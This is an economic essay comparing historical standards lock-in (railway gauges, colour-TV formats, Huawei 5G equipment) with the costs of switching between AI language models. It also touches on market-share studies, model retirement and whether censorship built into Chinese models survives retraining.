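The most common railway gauge, 4 feet 8.5 inches, comes from coal lines near Newcastle where the English engineer George Stephenson tested early locomotives. He added half an inch to their gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. His rivals for that contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (Puffert, 2001) reports that Stephenson gave no particular thought to which width was best. His gauge spread because he and his protégés built railways abroad, and because foreign engineers copied what they took to be best practice or laid track to fit British locomotives. More than half of the world's railway routes now use it, although most engineers would prefer something a little wider.

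This case supports early deployment abroad, but there were exceptions. The Netherlands, the German state of Baden, Russia and Spain all chose wider gauges in the late 1830s and 1840s because their engineers thought these more advanced. Puffert rejects the popular story that Russia chose its gauge to slow down invaders. The Netherlands and Baden converted in the 1850s. Russia and Spain exchanged little rail traffic with the middle of Europe until their own networks had grown large and expensive to change, and they still have their wider gauges.

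Puffert built a computer model to explain this pattern. It has 256 local railways on a grid, and each chooses one of two gauges when it opens. Apart from any technical merits, the value of a gauge to a railway is

E = μM + νN

where M is the number of immediate neighbours that use the gauge, N is the number of railways in the connected network it would join, and μ and ν measure how much each of these is worth. Once the grid is full, a railway converts if

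E(other gauge) − E(current gauge) > C

where C is the cost of conversion. In the main version, μ is 1, ν is 0.08 and C is 10.

In one run, a broad-gauge network of 160 railways ended up next to two narrow-gauge networks, of 15 and 81. If a railway on the edge of the smallest network has equally many neighbours of each gauge, the M terms cancel and it gains about 0.08 × (160 − 15), or 11.6, by converting, which is more than the cost. A railway in the same position on the edge of the 81 would gain only about 6.3, so it keeps its gauge. All 15 railways in the smallest network converted, but only one of the 81 did. Puffert then changed one railway's preference very slightly, so that it chose the narrow gauge instead of the broad one. This joined the two narrow networks, and the narrow gauge eventually took over the whole grid.

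An early standard can survive next to a larger rival if its own network is already big when cross-border traffic becomes important. Waiting can also make a common standard much more expensive to adopt. Australia's colonies chose different railway gauges in the 1850s, when fixing the mismatch would have cost £15,000 to £20,000. The estimate rose to £2.4 million by 1897 and £12.1 million by 1913, and the separate state railways could not agree on how to divide the bill.

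### The southern United States converts in two days

Horatio Allen, the chief engineer of the South Carolina Canal and Rail Road Company, used a gauge of 5 feet, and most railways in the American South copied him. This mattered little while North and South exchanged few goods by rail, but trade grew after the Civil War.

By then the rest of North America was giving up its own mixture of gauges. In 1866 two railways with Stephenson's gauge paid an Ontario line between them to add a third rail so that their trains could run straight through. In 1869 the Pennsylvania Railroad leased three routes across Ohio and narrowed their tracks. Each conversion made the next one more profitable, and by the early 1880s only the South still widely used a different gauge.

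Converters between railway gauges existed, but they worked poorly. Steam hoists lifted each car at the border while workers swapped the wheel assemblies underneath. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) explains that this required extra track, extra clerks and yards full of spare wheels. The mismatched cars damaged the rails, had to run slowly and could tip over on curves.

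Even so, a railway deep inside the South would have lost by converting alone, because it would have cut itself off from its neighbours. A railway at the border would have gained little, since the break in gauge would only have moved to the other end of its line. The railways solved this problem through a cartel, the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, which already fixed prices and divided up traffic. In 1885 its members decided to convert together. Over about 36 hours from 31 May 1886, workers moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track.

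The railways had prepared for months. Ties' *The Days They Changed the Gauge* (1966) describes how workers hammered in the inner spikes beforehand, and how some new locomotives had dish-shaped wheels that fitted the new gauge when reversed. The railways chose 4 feet 9 inches to match the Pennsylvania Railroad's gauge, which was close enough to Stephenson's for trains to use both. They removed the last half inch later, during ordinary maintenance.

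Gross estimates that the gauge change cost at least $1.2 million, or $31 million in 2019 dollars. Scientific American Supplement's *The Change Of Gauge Of Southern Railroads In 1886* gives an average of $97.80 per mile for three of the railways and $191.53 for a fourth. The Louisville & Nashville spent about half of its conversion money on locomotives and cars. Another railway spent roughly 1.6 times the direct annual cost of its breaks of gauge, so the conversion paid for itself within two years if it eliminated that cost entirely.

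The southern standard lasted more than half a century, then disappeared in two days once the railways could act together. Gross thinks the change might not have happened at that time or on that scale without a cartel or a series of mergers. The cartel also kept most of the benefit for its members. Rail traffic on the shortest routes he studied rose by about half, drawn mainly from steamships, but freight prices did not fall.

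### Spain and Portugal keep their gauge

In July 2026 Spain's transport ministry rejected converting its rail network to the European track gauge. *Europa quiere acabar con la particular excepción ibérica del tren español* (de la Torre, 2026) reported that the work would take 30 years and cost €30 billion. Ara's *Transports believes that adapting the Iberian track gauge to the European one* (2026) put the cost at "at least" €20 billion, but the higher figure also appears in accounts of Spain's analysis for the European Commission. About 25 years earlier, Puffert had cited an estimate of $5 billion, which was already enough to deter the government.

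Portugal also decided to keep the Iberian gauge. Bustos (2026), in *Infraestruturas de Portugal opts to retain Iberian gauge*, reports that converting nearly the whole network of about 2,500 km would cost €6.4 billion to €6.9 billion, including new trains, and take between 17 and 30 years. Converting only the main corridor to Spain would save very little money and would leave Portugal with eight terminals for moving freight between trains and 17 installations for changing gauge. Portugal also can't sensibly convert before Spain does, because its standard-gauge lines would be isolated at the edge of an Iberian-gauge network.

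Portugal's estimate is about €2.6 million per kilometre, well over a thousand times the cost per kilometre of the American conversion in 2019 money. The two jobs are hardly comparable, since American workers moved a single rail three inches and the Iberian gauge is more than nine inches wider than standard gauge. A modern railway also has far more equipment attached to its track, and closing it for years would push passengers and freight onto the roads.

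Spain has instead kept its old gauge on most of its network and used the European standard for high-speed lines since the Madrid–Seville line opened in 1992. Upply's *Spain a new deal for combined transport to Europe* cites the regulator's figures, which show that the Iberian gauge fell from 80.6% of the network in 2010 to 70.5% in 2024. Many passenger trains can change gauge as they travel, and RailMarket's *Adif to build freight gauge changer at Irun for commercial simulation testing* describes a €2.28 million installation to test this for freight. These converters make the old gauge less inconvenient, which also weakens the case for replacing it.

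Converting only part of a rail network creates its own problems. Freight companies have bought 37 standard-gauge locomotives for a section of the Mediterranean coast that is due to convert, but they cannot run on the Iberian network, according to El Estrecho Digital's *The CNMC identifies the track gauge, electrification and signaling as the main* (2026).

India is still converting its lines after more than a century of mixed gauges. In August 2026 it opened another 56 km of a 284 km project in Madhya Pradesh. The project will cost 38.46 billion rupees, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Ministry of Railways inaugurates Kailaras-Sabalgarh-Birpur rail section in Madhya Pradesh* (2026). This includes an extension of the line, so the conversion alone should cost less. Spain's refusal is therefore a judgement about its own costs and benefits, and another government with an old gauge can reasonably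 decide differently.

None of these gauges came with rules about what a train could carry or who could ride on it, but some owners hoped to use them to control trade. Two North American systems chose unusual gauges partly to keep regional traffic for themselves, and many people suspected the same of Britain's Great Western Railway, whose track was 7 feet wide. In North America, the different gauges did more to keep traffic out than to keep it in. The Great Western also lost traffic, and it had fully converted to standard gauge by 1892.

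### Colour television and the politics of SECAM

In December 1953, American regulators approved the colour television system designed by the National Television System Committee (NTSC), more than 13 years before regular colour broadcasts began in Europe. Owners of black-and-white sets could watch the new broadcasts without buying a new television. Canada, Mexico, Japan, South Korea and much of Latin America adopted NTSC.

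European countries did not adopt NTSC, despite its long lead. Disturbances in an NTSC signal could change the colours on the screen, and European engineers had time to find remedies. The German company Telefunken developed PAL, which reverses part of the colour signal on every other line so that the errors largely cancel out. The French system, SECAM, sends two colour signals in turn, and the television stores each one for a line.

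President Charles de Gaulle's government treated SECAM as a matter of national independence, and a separate system also promised French manufacturers some protection. In March 1965, France and the Soviet Union agreed to develop SECAM together, just before a conference in Vienna that was supposed to choose one system for Europe. Neither that conference nor another in Oslo in 1966 produced an agreement. Britain and West Germany started broadcasting in PAL in the summer of 1967, and France and the Soviet Union started in SECAM that October. Most of the Soviet bloc and many former French colonies in Africa also adopted SECAM. Politics and old colonial ties strongly influenced which system countries used.

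People have often suspected that East Germany chose SECAM to stop its citizens from watching West German television. If so, it was a weak barrier, because a viewer with a SECAM set could still watch the western channels in black and white with sound, and a PAL decoder added colour. East German manufacturers later sold televisions that handled both systems. Romania, also in the Soviet bloc, chose PAL, and its television was still state-controlled.

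Events after 1989 are better evidence that the format and the programmes were separate. Polish television changed its political line when the communists lost power that year, but kept broadcasting in SECAM for several more years. East German television moved to PAL in 1990, and Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic followed during the decade. The switch was a smaller technical change than converting a railway to a new gauge, because the two systems used the same number of lines and frames and many households already had televisions that could show both.

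France and Russia kept SECAM until they ended analogue broadcasting, in 2011 and 2019 respectively. But French studios often produced programmes in PAL and converted them to SECAM only for transmission. Cheap converters let France keep its national broadcasting standard while its studios used more convenient equipment.

### How a Japanese standard spread through South America

American and European standards for digital television broadcast to aerials were in use by 1998, five years before Japan began broadcasting with its own. Brazil nevertheless chose the Japanese standard in June 2006. Brazilian broadcasters liked how well the signal reached mobile receivers, and Japan offered technical and industrial cooperation. Brazilian engineers added newer video compression to it and their own software for interactive programmes.

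Brazil and Japan then promoted the modified standard together. Peru, Argentina, Chile and Venezuela adopted it in 2009, and most of the rest of South America followed. Sharing a standard would create a larger market for televisions and decoders, so Brazil's choice gave its neighbours a reason to follow. Uruguay had already chosen the European standard but switched in 2010, before many households had bought European receivers. Colombia kept the European standard. Japan started last of the three, but most of South America adopted its standard because it found a large partner before the neighbouring countries had invested in another standard.

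Brazil adopted Japan's television standard without adopting all of Japan's rules. Japanese broadcasters encrypted their signals to limit copying, but Brazil left its free channels unencrypted. Brazil also decided for itself to provide for public channels devoted to government, education, culture and citizenship, in the same decree that adopted the standard. One Japanese practice did spread through the standard, which includes an emergency signal that can switch on a television to warn of an earthquake or tsunami. Peru adopted this warning system with Japanese help, but it had its own reason to want it because it also has earthquakes.

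Brazil's choice did not bind it for the next generation either. In August 2025 it adopted a new television system that uses American transmission technology. Viewers would have needed new receivers or adapters whichever country's technology Brazil chose, so Japan's role in the previous system gave it little protection.

### How 4G equipment helped Huawei to sell 5G

Huawei was a latecomer that took business from established European and American manufacturers, although Brad Smith used it as his precedent when he argued that the first AI supplier in a country would probably keep that market. Rhodium Group reports that Chinese suppliers had no share of the world market for mobile radio equipment at the start of the 2000s and now match the sales of suppliers from the United States and its partners. A protected home market helped them. Beijing reportedly told Chinese operators to reserve at least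 70% of their 4G purchases and over 90% of their 5G purchases for Huawei and ZTE, a smaller Chinese supplier. Generous export finance then helped the Chinese suppliers sell abroad.

Mobile equipment makers all work to common international standards, so a customer with a Samsung phone can use a Huawei or an Ericsson network. But the way equipment works together inside the network can make an operator dependent on one supplier. Most early 5G networks used the 4G network to set up and manage each connection, so the 4G and 5G base stations had to coordinate closely, which was much easier if the same company made both. An operator with Huawei's 4G equipment could buy 5G equipment from another supplier, but might then have to replace some of its working 4G equipment.

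In 2019 Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone warned governments that a full ban on Huawei could delay 5G by as much as two years, particularly if operators had to remove their existing 4G equipment (Fortune, 2019). The two companies had an interest in making a ban sound disruptive, but removals since then have been slow.

In the United States, most carriers with Chinese equipment were small and rural. Congress provided $1.9 billion in 2020 to pay for removing it. The regulator later put the cost at almost $5 billion, and many carriers asked for more time while they waited for the rest of the money. Congress authorised about $3 billion more in December 2024.

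Britain decided in July 2020 that operators must remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. They had until the end of 2023 to remove it from the *core*, the central computers that control the network. BT, the former state monopoly, narrowly missed that date. BT expected the removal to cost about £500 million between 2020 and 2025, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Germany orders ban on Chinese 5G network components*.

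Germany waited until July 2024, and its terms are gentler. Cullen International's *Update on 5G security measures across Europe* (2024) explains that operators must stop using critical Huawei and ZTE components in the core by the end of 2026. They can keep the two companies' antennas but must replace the software that manages the antennas by the end of 2029. Mobile World Live's *Germany to phase out Huawei, ZTE from 5G by end-2029* reports that the government wrote these terms into contracts with the country's three established operators. Huawei replied that nobody had produced specific evidence of a security risk. When Germany announced the plan, it was unclear who would pay for it.

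Germany's compromise changes the network's management software but keeps the antennas, which are expensive to replace. Officials were more worried about the software because they feared a foreign company could use it to interfere with the network. Germany hopes to reduce that risk without paying for a completely new network.

Other European countries moved slowly too. At about the time of Germany's decision, only 10 of the 21 EU countries with the legal power to restrict such suppliers had used it, according to Telecoms Tech News. Strand Consult, a consultancy critical of Huawei, estimates that suppliers that governments consider high-risk accounted for about 30% of the EU's networks at the start of 2026, down from about 45% a few years earlier. Removal can also face legal obstacles. An Estonian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether an order to remove installed equipment could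 amount to expropriation.

Huawei and ZTE have made roughly half of all 5G radio equipment sales outside China and the G7 since 2018, according to Rhodium Group. Earlier purchases may have locked these countries in, but they also had good reasons to buy again. Chinese suppliers offer complete networks, often with subsidies, and many of these governments do not share the US government's fears. The sales figures do not show how many operators would switch if a rival offered the same price.

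European operators did not switch suppliers voluntarily either. Governments valued security highly, but operators were mostly concerned with the cost, so they switched only when a legal order or a negotiated contract required it. Britain's timetable suggests that this kind of lock-in can be undone, though doing so can take seven years and cost one company hundreds of millions of pounds.

The arguments in Britain and Germany over Huawei's mobile network equipment were about spying, sabotage and reliable supply. Huawei's base stations did not restrict what people could say on the telephone. Chinese companies have also sold surveillance systems abroad, but an operator can buy base stations without buying a surveillance system.

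### What a replaceable model shares with these systems

The four features that mattered most in these contests apply quite differently to a language model that a ministry reaches through a simple connection.

| | Railway gauge | Television format | Mobile equipment | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical plant to replace | Track and trains | Transmitters and household sets | Radios, antennas and core computers | None if rented; an importer's own servers can usually run another model |
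| Need to match others | Strong between connected railways | Strong between broadcaster and viewer | Strong between one operator's 4G and 5G | Weak between users |
| Converters | Slow or costly, especially for freight | Cheap between PAL and SECAM | Common standards, less reliable inside a network | Routing tools, though staff must test the results |
| Equipment that handles several standards | Third rails, trains with adjustable wheels | Multi-standard televisions | Phones | Software that uses several suppliers |

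In Puffert's terms, μ and ν are close to zero for such a model. A ministry can therefore switch alone, without a cartel to organise the move, whereas a southern railway had to wait for its neighbours. The ministry can also move one task at a time to a new supplier while the old one handles the rest.

Suppliers also retire closed models every year or two, so customers have to move to a new model anyway. Switching to another supplier's model at that point would add little to the cost, much as changing gauge would add little for a railway that already had to relay its whole network.

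An agent platform resembles a mobile network more closely, because it can tie a ministry's memory and tools together, much as Huawei's 4G equipment favoured its own 5G. A ministry that replaces the model but keeps the platform is doing something like what Germany did when it replaced Huawei's management software but kept the antennas.

Rhodium Group expects Beijing to try to turn the popularity of Chinese models into reliance on Chinese applications, devices and data centres. If Beijing succeeds, the Huawei case will become a better guide to AI than it is now.

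The comparison with older technologies understates the risk of exported AI in one important respect, because a model writes the content that people receive. Railway gauges and television formats do not alter what they carry, and a good converter delivers the same coal or the same film. When a router sends a citizen's question about Taiwan to a Chinese model instead of an American one, the citizen may get a different answer or none. Polish broadcasters could change their politics and keep SECAM, but a ministry that wants different politics from its AI has to replace the model, retrain it, or try to control its answers with instructions and filters.

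## What it costs to replace a model in practice

A ministry that dislikes a model's politics can replace the model. Connecting the new one can be trivial, but the work that follows is expensive. On the marketplace OpenRouter, a buyer changes models by editing a single line of text (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*). A ministry that connects directly to one supplier has more code to rewrite, although routing software can handle many of the differences between suppliers.

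### The work behind a change of model

An organisation may have spent months adapting its instructions to one model, and another model may follow them differently. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, list this as one reason customers might not move to a cheaper model. Taboga (2026), an economist at the Bank of Italy, adds in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that companies tune their internal tests to one model's behaviour and set up credentials and access rules for their agents. There are few public figures on how much work this takes, but it must vary a great deal, since a tool that sorts letters by subject needs much less checking than one that advises people on their benefits.

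An organisation needs to do some testing even when it keeps the same open-weight model and only changes the company that hosts it. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compared hosts of identical models and found that in about 14% of cases, a host took more than five times as long as the fastest one to begin answering. Hosts may also accept less text at once or run the model with less numerical precision.

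Switching models during a long conversation adds a cost that is easier to measure. A chatbot usually sends the whole conversation history to the model with each new message. The supplier keeps a processed copy, called a *cache*, and charges much less for text it has already processed. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) tested the cost of switching to a model without that copy by sending identical histories to a DeepSeek model that had them in its cache and a Qwen model that did not. The first message to Qwen cost about 13 times as much as another message to DeepSeek with a history of 10,000 tokens, and about 26 times as much with 200,000 tokens.

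The customer pays this extra cost only once per conversation, because the new supplier then has a cache too. Suppose another message to the old supplier costs 1 cent. Moving a conversation of 200,000 tokens would then cost about 26 cents, and moving 10,000 such conversations would cost the ministry about $2,500 more than staying. DeepSeek itself would have charged about 47 cents to process the same history from scratch. Moving therefore costs more because the customer loses the cache discount, not because the new supplier charges higher prices.

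An agent's notes are harder to move to a new model than a conversation is. Goyal and Ray found that accuracy can fall when one model relies on notes that another wrote. Fine-tuning cannot be moved at all, because it alters the weights of one particular model. The organisation can reuse its training examples, but it has to train and test again. In a theoretical paper, *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson (2026) expects routing software to make it cheaper to change suppliers in many cases. He thinks dependence will last where a product relies on one model's special features, its capacity for long texts or its fine-tuning system.

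For a government, staff time and paperwork may cost more than any of this. Staff have to learn the new model's weaknesses, security officials have to approve the supplier, and lawyers have to agree on who pays when something goes wrong. Taboga points out that banks, hospitals and public administrations need a supplier they can hold liable, and downloading a model does not give them one. These costs are largely missing from the research because the most detailed public data come from OpenRouter, where customers pay as they go. Those data are useful for studying how buyers behave when most of the practical obstacles are small, but poorly suited to measuring the obstacles themselves.

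### How quickly OpenRouter's customers move

In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) used daily usage figures for 249 models on OpenRouter, from 11 January to 11 April 2025, to study what happened when three new models appeared. Use of each jumped at first and settled within a few weeks, although it could keep growing more slowly after that.

Fradkin compared usage on OpenRouter before and after three model releases and found that their effects on other models differed. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell at once, while use of rival companies' models showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash soon overtook every comparable model without visibly taking traffic from any of them, so it probably attracted new work. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not visibly displace other models either, but Google was offering it in a free version with usage limits,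 and a full release might have had a different effect. A large application that joined OpenRouter in the same week as a release could have distorted these before-and-after comparisons.

He also noticed that users stayed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet even though Gemini 2.5 Pro was cheaper and scored higher on a coding test. Claude cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4%, while Gemini cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Users may have valued something the test didn't measure, trusted the brand, or used coding tools that worked better with Claude.

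Demirer and colleagues replaced this early study with a longer one in December 2025. By then the ten most popular models on OpenRouter had about 60% of the traffic, and none of the ten had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI had each held the largest share during the year. The study also confirmed that Claude 3.7's gains almost exactly matched Claude 3.5's losses. Users moved from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4 Sonnet in the same way when it was released, but a substantial number stayed with Claude 3.7.

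Zhang and colleagues, whose data covered the longest period (February 2024 to October 2026), found that a typical leading model lost half its share of OpenRouter's revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period, and 96% within a year. Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share. These findings are compatible with the Claude results because Demirer and colleagues looked at the 20 days on either side of a release, when a supplier's existing customers upgrade. Over a year, many rivals release something better.

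Zhang and colleagues followed individual applications on OpenRouter and found that models lost share within them, as developers who already used a model gave a growing part of their work to its rivals. Overall market share could not have shown this, because OpenRouter was growing so fast that a model could lose share simply because new customers chose something else. Revenue on the platform rose about twelvefold during a typical leading model's first year, while a model still on sale at the end of that year earned only about 8% less than at the start.

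Their explanation fits in one line. If a model's capability stays fixed while its rivals improve, then over a year

ln(share at the end ÷ share at the start) = −β × g

where β measures how strongly buyers respond to capability and g is the average improvement in rival models, with popular models counting for more. If β were 2 and g were 1.6, for example, the right side would be −3.2 and the model would keep about 4% of its original share. The formula has no term for the cost of switching, yet on average it matches how fast models lost share in 12 different uses. Among these customers, at least, switching costs do not seem to have slowed the decline much.

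The speed of replacement differed greatly by use, though. A leading model lost half its share in about nine weeks in programming and about seven months in role-play, while in translation there was no decline. Programmers benefit from every improvement, but people whose model already translates well enough have little reason to look for another. Much government work, such as summarising letters or explaining how to renew a passport, may be closer to translation. A ministry could then keep a model for years because nobody there needs a better one, even with no large barrier to leaving.

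Large organisations probably switch models more slowly. Zhang and colleagues expect this of companies that have formally tested and approved their systems. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found old and new versions in use at the same time in a sample of requests to hosted models, and suggests that existing integrations are a likely reason. The figures cover a single period, so they don't show how long customers take to switch.

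### Most customers rely on one model at a time

Fradkin reported that multi-homing, or using several models, was common. The two coding applications he looked at, Cline and Roo Code, and the two chat applications, SillyTavern and Shapes Inc, each sent their traffic to several models. But many people use each application, and each person might have used only one model.

Data on individual firms and applications, by contrast, show that most send all or nearly all of their work to one model. Demirer and colleagues found that, among companies buying model access through Microsoft's Azure cloud, the share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to almost 50% in mid-2025. Most of the companies that used several still gave over 90% of their work to one, which suggests that they were only trying out the others. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026)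 reports, from OpenRouter records, that 35.8% of applications used two or more models in April 2026.

An organisation that uses several models doesn't necessarily have a replacement ready for any of them. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 80.4% of the organisations that answered used several models. But a firm whose lawyers use Claude and whose accountants use Microsoft's Copilot would count among them, even if neither group had an alternative ready. The survey is weak evidence in any case, because only 0.5% of the people on a Harvard institute's mailing list responded, and three of the paper's four authors have advised technology companies, including Microsoft.

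Most customers therefore have not prepared in ways that would make switching models easy. They may still switch often, since a developer can use one model in March and another in June. However, *State of AI* (2026), by OpenRouter and one of its investors, Andreessen Horowitz, identified groups of early users who kept using the model they had started with. People also stay with a model because it suits them, so these groups don't show how difficult or expensive it would be to leave.

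### Why closed models kept 80% of the traffic in 2025

Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2025, although they cost several times as much as open-weight ones. Taboga presents this as evidence that switching costs matter. He cites MIT Sloan's summary of a study by Nagle and Yue, who are more cautious in the study itself.

In Nagle and Yue's data from May to September 2025, customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, even though the open models scored about 90% as well on standard tests. In the first half of 2025, an open model typically matched the best closed model on a difficult science test within 13 weeks, down from 27 a year earlier. Open models were used 63% to 88% less than closed models with similar prices and scores.

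Alibaba's open model Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the science test, by 75% to 67%, and on a coding test, by 52% to 46%. It also cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1. Customers still used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue estimate that customers worldwide could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by choosing better and cheaper open models, but they extrapolated from a marketplace with about 1% of global business or less.

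The paper offers ten possible explanations for why buyers choose closed models and says that its data cannot distinguish between them. One is switching costs. Closed models may also be better in ways that tests miss, such as safety or style. Buyers may want an established company to hold responsible, may not know about the alternatives, or may wrongly believe that using an open model exposes their data to competitors.

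According to Taboga, weekly traffic on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 7.49 trillion a year later, so nearly all of the later traffic was new. Closed models from the four leading American companies received about 61% of the increase, close to their initial 64% share. Someone starting a new project has little to move, so switching costs can hardly explain most of those choices. Existing customers may have reused old instructions in new projects, which would make switching costs matter somewhat more. Even so, quality and trust seem better explanations for most of the 80%.

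Customers also show some signs of inertia. Nagle and Yue note that they could have made part of the same saving by moving to a better and cheaper closed model, presumably a newer one. A preference for closed models cannot explain why they didn't switch. They may not have noticed the alternative, or may have thought the testing was not worth the trouble.

Closed models then lost share quickly. In June 2026 the investor Tunguz put them at 30.9% of the tokens that OpenRouter attributed to either closed or open models. Taboga calculates that closed models from the four American companies had 23% of all traffic in the week of 20 July, down from 62% in January. Taboga's figures leave out closed models from other companies, so they are not directly comparable with the 80%.

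Yet those four companies' closed models together processed nearly three times as many tokens in July as in January, even though they received only about 17% of the traffic added in those months. Their early lead seems to have helped them keep existing business much more than win new business. Token counts also exaggerate the commercial loss, because open models are cheap. In 2025, open models had about 20% of the tokens but only about 4% of the revenue.

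In much of the world, most people have not yet started to use AI, so an exporter that leads among a country's first users could keep most of them and still lose its lead if later users choose another model.

### Sunflower, SEA-LION and Lindy

The makers of Uganda's Sunflower left Qwen gradually by choosing Gemma for newer work. According to Munga, Gemma's smaller models cost about the same to train as Qwen 3. The developers could benefit from Gemma's lower running costs and its ability to handle speech without first converting their existing model. They would have had to repeat the training on Ugandan languages, but could presumably reuse the texts they had collected. It is unclear how long this took.

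AI Singapore reportedly moved SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, from Meta's Llama to Qwen. Both are open-weight models, so the team would have needed to repeat its regional training and testing on the new base. The cost is hard to estimate without an account of the time and computing power involved, but the move suggests that a government-backed programme can replace an American base model with a Chinese one.

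According to a CNBC report cited by Taboga, the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Lindy must have expected the switch to cost less than it would save, though the report does not show by how much.

Lindy's case also suggests that heavy users will find it easiest to leave. Rewriting instructions and running tests cost roughly the same however often an organisation uses a model, but the savings grow with use. If a change costs $400,000, a company that saves $3 million a year recovers the money in less than two months, while a ministry that saves $150,000 a year needs nearly three years. Small countries and small agencies could therefore stay with a model that a large customer would abandon, even if they faced the same technical problems.

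Sunflower's developers moved from a Chinese to an American model, and Lindy did the reverse. Neither is reported to have cared about the model's content rules. They switched for cost and usefulness, and took on a different model developer's choices as a side effect. An exporter could gain or lose influence over what people read in the same way, though retraining by an importer may reduce that influence.

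### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. One was Fable 5, which had been available for only a few days. Rhodium Group reports that the order came after somebody discovered a *jailbreak*, a way around the model's safeguards, and that it cut off all users, including Americans. Both models returned on 1 July.

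The withdrawal could be a valuable test because it forced customers to find a substitute. If foreign users had moved to rivals and stayed there, switching would look easy and inexpensive. If they had all come back, the reason could be that switching was difficult or expensive, or that Fable 5 was better. Taboga reports that it still ranked above the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. Telling these explanations apart would require following individual customers before, during and after the withdrawal, and comparing what they paid and how well each model did their work. There appear to be no public figures on where foreign users went or how many returned.

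Even with such figures, the test would be weak. Few organisations could have built much around Fable 5 in its first days, so most had little to lose by switching. Those that needed a substitute could use an older Claude model and keep the same supplier, and those not in a hurry could wait 19 days. The low American share of OpenRouter traffic in late July is also inconclusive, since Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July and open models had been gaining for months.

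The clearest effect was on what customers said they wanted next. Besides the new interest in open-weight models, Rhodium Group sees organisations dividing their work, using the strongest closed models for complex tasks, cheap open-weight models for routine ones, and their own computers for sensitive material. A customer who divides work this way has already done some of the work of switching. A short interruption may therefore make a supplier less likely to win future contracts, even if every user comes back.

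### What retirement takes from the incumbent

When a supplier retires a model, its customers must switch models even if they stay with the supplier. Its advantage over a rival therefore shrinks to the extra cost of moving to the rival's model instead of the supplier's next one. For the ministry in the earlier example, that extra cost was 250,000. In a real case, it depends on which work the customer must do regardless of the model it chooses.

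| Part of the cost | Moving to the supplier's next model | Moving to a rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| Interface code | Usually little | Little with routing software, more if the system uses special features |
| Instructions and tests | Check everything again | Check everything again, probably with more rewriting |
| Stored history and memory | Usually stays in place | Export and convert, with some risk of loss |
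| Fine-tuned version | Train again | Train again |
| Staff habits | Some relearning | More relearning, especially if the product changes too |
| Approval and contract | Often covered by existing terms | New security review and new terms |

Testing and fine-tuning account for little of the difference, because the customer has to repeat them in both cases. The remaining differences come from memory, approval and contracts. A government could reduce these in advance by approving several suppliers at once and keeping its own records.

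Zhang and colleagues found that developers announced a model's retirement after a median of 11 months and stopped offering it after 16. By the time of the announcement, the model's revenue share had typically fallen to a fortieth of its peak. Retirement therefore matters most for the customers who would otherwise have kept using the model longest, probably including many public bodies.

The retirement of a model does not necessarily free the ministries using it from the supplier. A ministry that accepts the next model also accepts the supplier's current content policy, which may be stricter or looser than the one it first agreed to. If a rival retires its models just as often, switching would not spare the ministry similar upgrade costs later, so those costs give it no extra reason to leave.

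Forced replacements give the ministry a reason to choose an open-weight model it can run itself, because nobody can force it to replace its own copy. Suppose the ministry would otherwise pay 150,000 for an upgrade every 16 months. At a discount rate of 5%, avoiding the next two upgrades after this one is worth about 272,000 today, slightly more than the extra 250,000 it costs to leave now. The ministry would still have to pay for servers and would miss any improvements in newer models, so leaving may not be the better choice.

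Once the ministry runs its own copy, however, it can keep using that model without paying for upgrades, and a new supplier must offer enough to justify the full cost of switching. A downloaded model, along with any refusals in its weights, could stay in use in a government office long after the closed models of its generation are no longer available.

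## Whether built-in content rules survive retraining by the importer

An office that runs its own copy of a Chinese model can train it further to remove the refusals it came with. The Californian search company Perplexity did this with DeepSeek's R1 in February 2025. In English, its version gave more nuanced answers on most contentious Chinese subjects. But when China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, asked about Taiwan in Chinese, it still got the answer that the island "has been an inalienable part of China since ancient times".

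### Where the rules enter

Developers train a chatbot in stages. During *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, along with the gaps and emphases of that text. *Instruction training* gives it example answers to imitate. In *preference training*, people or other models judge which of several answers is better, and the developer adjusts the weights to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Whoever runs the finished model can also put filters around it.

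| Stage | What it can add | Does it come with the download? | What an importer needs to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Knowledge, gaps, the tone of common sources | Yes | New text on the missing subjects |
| Instruction training | Refusals and stock answers | Yes | New example answers |
| Preference training | A leaning towards some kinds of answer | Yes | New examples or comparisons |
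| Filters | Blocked questions, answers that stop halfway | No | Nothing, if it runs its own copy |

Chinese regulation affects both model weights and filters. Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that developers must use lawful training data and prevent illegal content by screening it and retraining their models. During an enforcement campaign in 2025, the developer Baichuan tightened its standards for collecting web text, and the company 360 improved the software that recognises and blocks sensitive material.

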